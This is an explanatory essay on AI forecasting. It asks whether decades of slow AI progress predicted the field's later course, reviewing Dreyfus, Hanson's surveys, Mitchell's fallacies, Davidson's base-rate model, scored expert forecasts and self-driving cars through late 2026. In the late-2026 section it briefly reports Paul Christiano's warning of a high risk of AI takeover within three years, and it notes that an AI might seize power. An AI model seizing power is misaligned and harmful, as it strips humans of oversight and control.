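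This is good evidence about individuals and organisations, since the samples are large and the three fields are very different, but it is weaker evidence about a problem that a whole field shares. Thousands of people had already won grants, so an applicant knew success was possible, but nobody has made a general cure for cancer. A field can also produce attempts faster just by growing. Cancer researchers, for example, published far more trials each year while the years of life saved per trial fell.

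### Which signs came first?

| Sign | Protein shapes | Mathematics | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | Deep learning | AI models that reason and write proofs | Stronger magnets |
| New input | More known shapes and sequences | Much more computing power | Private investment |
| Shorter gaps between advances | Larger gains from one contest to the next | Yes, from 2025 | Only for lasers, and not consistently |
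| Quick test of a new attempt | Yes | Yes, if a computer can check the proof | No, a large machine can take decades |
| Outcome | Largely solved in 2020 | Many problems solved in 2026 | No power plant yet |

Both stalls ended after a new tool appeared, but fusion has a new tool too, and new tools also came before the many cancer treatments that raised false hopes. The cases differ more clearly in how quickly researchers can test an attempt. AlphaFold's developers could check predictions against thousands of known protein shapes in a day, and a mathematician can have a computer check a proof. A fusion engineer has to build the machine first, and a cancer researcher has to wait for a trial. But three cases are too few to establish a rule, and mathematicians could also check proofs throughout the long stalls.

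Breakthroughs often came without steady progress on the final goal beforehand. In protein structure prediction, for example, scores on the hardest proteins hardly moved for a decade. Experts didn't agree that a solution was near, either. Forecasters who wait for steady progress or expert agreement will often be late.

Forecasters who react to every promising sign will make the opposite mistake. Suppose a new tool and shortening gaps appear before 80% of endings, but also in 40% of the decades in which a stall continues. Seeing them should double the odds of a solution, so a forecaster who had given it a 6% chance over the next ten years should raise that to about 11%. If the signs appeared in only 4% of the decades without a solution, she should raise it to 56%. Nobody has counted how often the signs turn out to be false alarms, because people seldom write histories of promising decades that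 led nowhere.

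## How well has slow progress predicted the course of AI?

The decades in which AI looked promising but led nowhere are unusually well documented, because the field's founders published their forecasts and critics collected them. From 1965 onwards, critics used this record to argue that human-level AI was much harder than its builders believed, and some calculated how many decades or centuries it would take. AI has since advanced far enough for us to test these arguments.

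### The early promises

The field got its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which asked for ten men and two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire to study how machines could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. McCarthy and his colleagues thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one such problem in a summer, which is less than the thinking machine people sometimes say they promised. Their view of the main obstacle turned out to matter more than their timetable. They wrote that computers might be too small and slow to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but that the major obstacle was writing good enough programs.

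Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, made bolder predictions. In 1957 he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. People often date this prediction to 1965, when he reprinted it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late. AI systems did not begin to prove important new theorems with little human help until 2025 and 2026.

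As with cancer, it matters whose expectations we compare with the outcome. For Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) read many of the original forecasts and found that people often exaggerate them. Simon's famous line, for example, comes from a passage in which he expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take more than 50 years. Most of the field was therefore more cautious than its best-known members.

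Funding fell in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, in slumps researchers call AI winters. Muehlhauser thinks the boom between them was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists, and had little to do with human-level AI. If he is right, the failed forecasts of human-level AI come largely from 1956 to 1973 and from a small group of people who shared the same assumptions, so the failures are not independent pieces of evidence.

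### Dreyfus and the man in the tree

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a report by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, is the best-known early case against the optimists. Dreyfus described a recurrent pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulties. Simon and two colleagues announced a chess program in 1958, and a ten-year-old novice beat it in 1960. Programmers quickly built a mechanical dictionary for translating languages, but after ten years and about $16 million of government money they still had no good translations. Dreyfus quoted Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on translation, as saying that researchers had solved many problems but only the simplest ones.

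Dreyfus also tried to explain the pattern. He thought people solve problems either by counting out the possibilities one by one, as a computer does, or by zeroing in on what matters. A chess player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move, yet notices at once that a rook is undefended. Dreyfus doubted that the player notices this through a fast unconscious search, because a search that good could continue until it found the best move. On this view, early programs succeeded at tasks that need only counting out and stalled at the rest. Dreyfus compared their success to climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the Moon, because he thought improving the programs would not lead to intelligence.

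Dreyfus repeated the argument half a century later in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). He held that limited early success is not a valid basis for predicting final success, and that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI at all.

Muehlhauser judged Dreyfus's 1965 report largely correct about the methods of its time, and for roughly the right reasons. *AI prediction case study 2*, a later assessment of Dreyfus as a forecaster, also credits him with correctly predicting that the optimism would fade. But Dreyfus also thought that digital computers were near their limit, and that good chess and everyday language were beyond it. Deep Blue later won at chess by examining about 200 million positions a second, and neural networks running on digital computers learned to use language without anyone writing the rules.

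Muehlhauser offers a more charitable reading, in which Dreyfus often used "digital computer" to mean a computer programmed in the style of the 1960s. On that reading, Dreyfus would have been right that the field needed a different approach. But his argument gave no basis for predicting when that approach would arrive or how quickly it would work once it did. Early success doesn't show whether the goal is near or far away.

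### Hanson's survey

In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson, who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, used the field's slow progress to estimate when AI would reach human level. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that his own area of AI had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues at a conference roughly agreed. At that pace the rest would take 180 to 380 years, and Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

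Hanson kept asking experienced researchers the question until 2017. He asked them to judge each field as it was defined twenty years earlier, so that nobody could redefine it to fit whatever had succeeded. The table shows some of the answers from AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* and how much time would be left at the same pace.

| Subfield | Year of answer | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
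|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Explanations that people can understand | 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

The result depends heavily on who answers. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the same arithmetic to Hanson's answers and to a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. Counting from 2020, Hanson's answers imply a median wait of 372 years, and the 2016 answers imply 36. Within the 2016 survey, answers from people with less than ten years in their field imply 24 years, and answers from the eight people with at least twenty years imply 142. The veterans may have had better judgment, but the gap could also arise if most of the progress was recent, because their averages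 would include slow years from before the newcomers started.

This kind of forecast depends heavily on whether progress is accelerating. Suppose a field has covered 5% of the distance to its goal in twenty years. It needs another 380 years at a constant speed, but only another 21 if its speed has been doubling every five years and continues to. Hanson asked his respondents about acceleration, and several had seen none. In the 2016 survey, 67% said that progress in their field was speeding up.

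His survey predicted dates badly but was better at predicting the order of events. Among the unfinished fields in its table, language was advancing fastest, and AI systems were writing fluent essays ten years after an expert had implied a wait of eighty years. Robotic grasping was among the slowest fields, and robots are still clumsy at it.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025), then a researcher at Epoch AI, used Hanson's survey as an example of a general mistake. He accepted that extrapolation often works for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but argued that for tasks it can't do at all, there is no trend to extend and progress may start suddenly. He reproduced the AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 list of what AI could and couldn't do, which didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

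Erdil preferred to start from the human brain, which shows how much computing is enough for intelligence with a good algorithm. He assumed that finding such an algorithm would take between the computing already done, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and an upper bound of 10⁴⁵ for all of evolution. He treated each tenfold step in that range as equally likely to be the last one needed. If the total grew a thousandfold by 2030, it would cover three of the fifteen steps, giving a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halved this to 10% in case the model was wrong, then argued that the true figure should be significantly higher because engineers have options that evolution lacked. This is the log-uniform model again, so the estimate depends on an upper limit that nobody knows well.

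### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gave Hanson the 5% estimate for analogical reasoning. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) argued that researchers kept underestimating the problem because of four common assumptions.

Mitchell argues that it is a mistake to treat success at a narrow task as a step along a continuous path to general intelligence, a criticism Dreyfus also made. Another mistake is to assume that whatever people find hard must be hard for machines. Computers play superb chess, but engineers struggle to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. Researchers also name tests after human skills, such as "reading comprehension", and then take a high score as proof of the skill, although a program can often score well by exploiting statistical shortcuts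 in the questions. Most researchers also assume that intelligence needs only a brain, whereas Mitchell thinks that bodies and emotions may be essential to it.

She set no date for human-level AI, so her forecast can't be judged too slow or too fast. She expected the cycle of booms and winters to continue, but five years later there has been no winter. Her first point has held up worst, because training a model only to predict text improved its translation, programming and mathematics together. Her second has held up well, since by late 2026 AI had solved famous problems in mathematics but robots still couldn't handle a mouse pup. Her warning about the names of tests also still applies, because a high score on a test of research skills doesn't mean that a model can do a researcher's job.

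### What 64 years of failure were worth

Hanson's respondents tried to measure progress, but Davidson deliberately left it out of his forecast. He imagined someone who had been isolated since 1956 and knew only how much effort had gone into AI each year and that AGI had not arrived. He asked what chance this person should give to AGI by 2036.

If each year counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. There had been 64 failures, or years without AGI, by the end of 2020, so the chance that the next 16 years would also fail is 65/81, or 80%. But the rule had initially given those 64 failures a chance of only 1 in 65, so the record is strong evidence against the rule. With Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the chance of 16 more failures is 363/379, which leaves a 4% chance of AGI by the same date.

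He then measured attempts by research effort instead of years. A first-trial probability of 1 in 300 a year assumes a field that grows at an ordinary pace, which he took to be 4.3% a year. Judging by published papers, AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, so each year contained as many 1% increases in total research as two and a half ordinary years. On this count, AI research had failed about 159 times by 2020 and would make about 40 more attempts by 2036. The chance of success by 2036 is then 40 / (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

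His third count used the computing power of the largest training run, in which an AI system learns from data. Between 1956 and 2020, the computing power a dollar could buy rose by a factor of about 10¹¹, and he assumed that spending on the largest run rose from $1 to the $4.6 million that OpenAI's GPT-3 was thought to have cost. In the main version, he treated five doublings of computing power as equal to one doubling of research. This gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest run by then cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. He also tried versions based on how much computing the brain and evolution have done, some of which start the count only when computers become powerful enough to be serious candidates for AGI. Including these raised his central estimate to 15%.

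| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% rise in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

For his overall estimate, he initially gave each kind of trial a weight of 30% and gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that nobody will ever develop AGI. After adjusting the weights for the failures so far, he got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave a chance of between 1% and 18% by 2036.

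Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was weak evidence against AGI by 2036. Someone who started with a chance of 1 in 300 a year would have given AGI a 5.1% chance of arriving in the first 16 years after Dartmouth. After 64 years of failure, she would give it a 4.2% chance of arriving in the next 16 years. Her estimate falls only slightly because she had not expected success so soon. An estimate far below 5% must therefore come mostly from an initial belief that AGI is very hard.

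Davidson listed several weaknesses of the model. It leaves out how close AI systems are to AGI and how fast they are improving, which many people consider the best evidence. Like other models that allow success at any moment, it gives AGI too high a chance in the first few years. It assumes the same chance of success in every trial, and its forecast would barely change if the definition of AGI were slightly easier to meet. In addition, anyone who chooses a first-trial probability today already knows that the first 64 years did not produce AGI, and may set it too low for that reason and so count those failures twice.

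His assumptions about spending were also soon out of date. He described $100 million for the largest training run by 2036 as conservative, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than that to train.

### Scoring the forecasts

We can't yet score forecasts of AGI for 2036, but we can score some forecasts of smaller steps. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. Seven years later Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, found that the experts had been too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six. They had correctly predicted 2023 for the essay.

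When Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, the forecasts were much less accurate. Alexander counted nine milestones that arrived earlier than the experts' median date and none that arrived later. Some had already been reached before the survey. The experts expected a program to beat top poker players in 2027, for example, but one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT reached five more milestones about three months after the survey, though the experts had expected them to take between four and ten years.

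Alexander suspects that many experts pick a number of years that sounds reasonable and give the same number whenever someone asks. Between the two surveys, which were six years apart, the typical predicted date moved back by three years. Forecasts made this way can seem accurate for a while and then fail badly when progress speeds up. The wording of a question also had a large effect. In 2016, experts expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but not to be able to take over every occupation until 2138.

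Even the favorable assessment of the 2016 forecasts came too early. The experts had expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, which was about forty years too late. In 2023 nobody could count this as an error, because AI had not yet reached the milestone. Checking long-range forecasts early reveals the ones that were too optimistic but misses many that were too pessimistic.

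Professional forecasters also underestimated progress in mathematics. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI performance on MATH, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) drawn from school competitions. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of the problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt thought the second figure surprisingly high. By June 2022 Google's Minerva had reached 50.3%, almost the score forecast for 2025.

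The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, a tournament for experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The superforecasters' median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI models reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of about 10%, and the experts about 25%. General forecasting skill didn't help, perhaps because a habit of expecting little change works well for most world events.

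Forecasts over a single year have been much better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of the year, and Epoch AI reviewed the results.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result | Forecasters were |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts' score = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
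| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% | Slightly too fast |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Far too slow |
| Americans who name computers and technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too fast |

These forecasters were atypical, since most had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Yet even they predicted only about half of the actual revenue. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so a good record over one year is weak evidence of who is right about AGI.

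### The state of late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

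OpenAI also published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, calculated from these data that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown. The data come from one company and cover only predictions of its own code, so they may not represent the whole field. But they provide a continuous measure of progress, which cancer researchers lack.

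Informed people still disagree widely about what comes next. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that, assuming this happens this century, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

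Christiano and the panel could in principle both be right, because they are forecasting different events, and an AI system might be able to seize power without outperforming top professionals in every occupation. The panel also answered in April and May, before most of the year's breakthroughs in mathematics. Still, its superforecasters belong to a group that badly underestimated AI in 2022, which is a reason to suspect that 2047 is too late. It is a weaker reason to believe the three-year forecast, because 2047 could be too late without any particular earlier date being correct.

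### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are AI's closest parallel to the War on Cancer. Mitchell recounts that in 2015 and 2016 newspapers and carmakers said they would arrive in 2020. In 2019 Elon Musk promised over a million cars with full self-driving within a year, but, like the earlier predictions, this did not happen on time.

The software engineer Steve Newman explained the delay to self-driving cars in *The AI Progress Paradox* (Second Thoughts, 2023). He thinks some problems become apparent only gradually. Engineers can't learn how a car copes with windblown rubbish until it can stay in its lane, and it won't meet many fire engines until it can handle rubbish. By 2023, people were disabling the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and one car had driven into wet concrete. Newman sees the same process in cancer research, where scientists found drugs that attacked cancer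 cells and then had to deal with tumours that mutated and became resistant. Each solution exposed another problem, so estimates of the remaining work grew even as researchers made progress.

Simple arithmetic explains why the last layers take so long. Suppose engineers need to see a hundred failures to make a car ten times as reliable. They need 100,000 miles of driving if the car fails once every 1,000 miles, but 100 million if it fails once every million miles. Each tenfold improvement therefore takes ten times as much driving as the one before.

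In 2023, Newman said self-driving cars were still not ready for widespread use, though a contest had started the race to build them in 2007. Cruise, one of the two leading American companies, lost its California permit for driverless cars that October after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner later closed the service. But the other, Waymo, grew from about 10,000 paid rides a week in 2023 to about 400,000 in six American metropolitan areas in early 2026. Waymo estimates that its cars have about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have on the same roads.

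Self-driving cars have kept running into new problems. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped in the streets and blocked traffic. So the sceptics were right about 2020 and about the long tail of rare difficulties in driving. But anyone who concluded in 2023 that Waymo's service would stay marginal was wrong within about two years. A company can sell rides in the cities where its cars work well while its engineers work on the remaining problems. Similarly, doctors can cure some kinds of cancer without having a general cure.

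Newman applied the same reasoning to AGI and expected it to take decades. He argued that language models had succeeded only at tasks that a qualified person could do in a few minutes with no background knowledge of a project. He compared these successes to a tennis player's titles, which don't suggest that she will soon win the Tour de France. His description was fair in 2023. Three years later, agents were completing nearly half of research tasks that take hours, so they passed that limit much sooner than he expected.

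### Why counting years misled people

The sceptics' argument failed mainly because they treated each year of AI research as a similar attempt, even though the computing power behind each attempt was growing enormously. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung phone of 2015 does arithmetic about 2.9 million times as fast as that computer. Deep neural networks, the basis of today's AI, had existed since the 1970s, but forty years of disappointing results were mostly evidence about small networks. Deep networks succeeded widely only after about 2010, when researchers had faster chips, huge datasets from the web and better training methods.

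By Davidson's figures, spending on the largest training runs rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. If spending grows tenfold at each step, all the earlier steps together add up to only about a ninth of the latest one. So a forecaster who counted the years of failure up to 2018 was counting experiments that were mostly tiny by 2018 standards.

Measuring progress by computing power can also mislead. Under one hypothesis Davidson considered, AGI had an even chance of arriving by the time a training run used as much computation as a human brain does in thirty years, about 10²⁴ operations. The largest runs passed that point around 2023, according to Erdil, but AGI did not immediately follow. Better algorithms and data also matter, and nobody knows how much of each AGI requires.

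The other mistake was to ignore partial progress that people could measure. Someone who knows only that AGI has not arrived can't distinguish 1990 from 2020, although by 2020 GPT-3 could write passable prose. With Davidson's central first-trial probability, and each calendar year counted as a trial, the chance of AGI from 2027 to 2036 is 2.6%. That figure would be the same if AI had made no progress since 2020. Davidson offered his estimate only as a starting point, to combine with evidence about how capable AI systems are.

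Hanson did use partial progress, but he relied on researchers' impressions of how far they had come, which required them to guess the total distance. Test scores and pretraining loss can be measured without that guess, but nobody knows what score or loss would amount to AGI.

### Where the sceptics still have a point

Slow progress is still a fair predictor where AI depends on slow or expensive trials in the physical world. A robot can't practise handling fragile objects millions of times without breaking many of them, and simulations don't yet copy touch well enough to replace that practice. Experts in 2016 expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, which was too optimistic, although they were far too pessimistic about theorems.

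The record also justifies doubt about tasks that need very high reliability. If a research project consists of ten tasks, any one failure ruins it, and an agent completes each task with a probability of 46%, the agent finishes about one project in 2,400. At 90% per task it finishes about a third of them, and at 99% about nine in ten. An agent can do well on single tasks and remain almost useless for long unsupervised projects, then become useful fairly quickly as its success rate passes 90%. Agents are valuable long before that when people check each step and correct the failures.

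A forecaster who predicted every ten years since 1956 that AGI would not arrive in the next decade would have been right seven times, a better record than Simon's. But she would make the same prediction even if AGI were about to arrive, so her record gives little help in recognising when it is.
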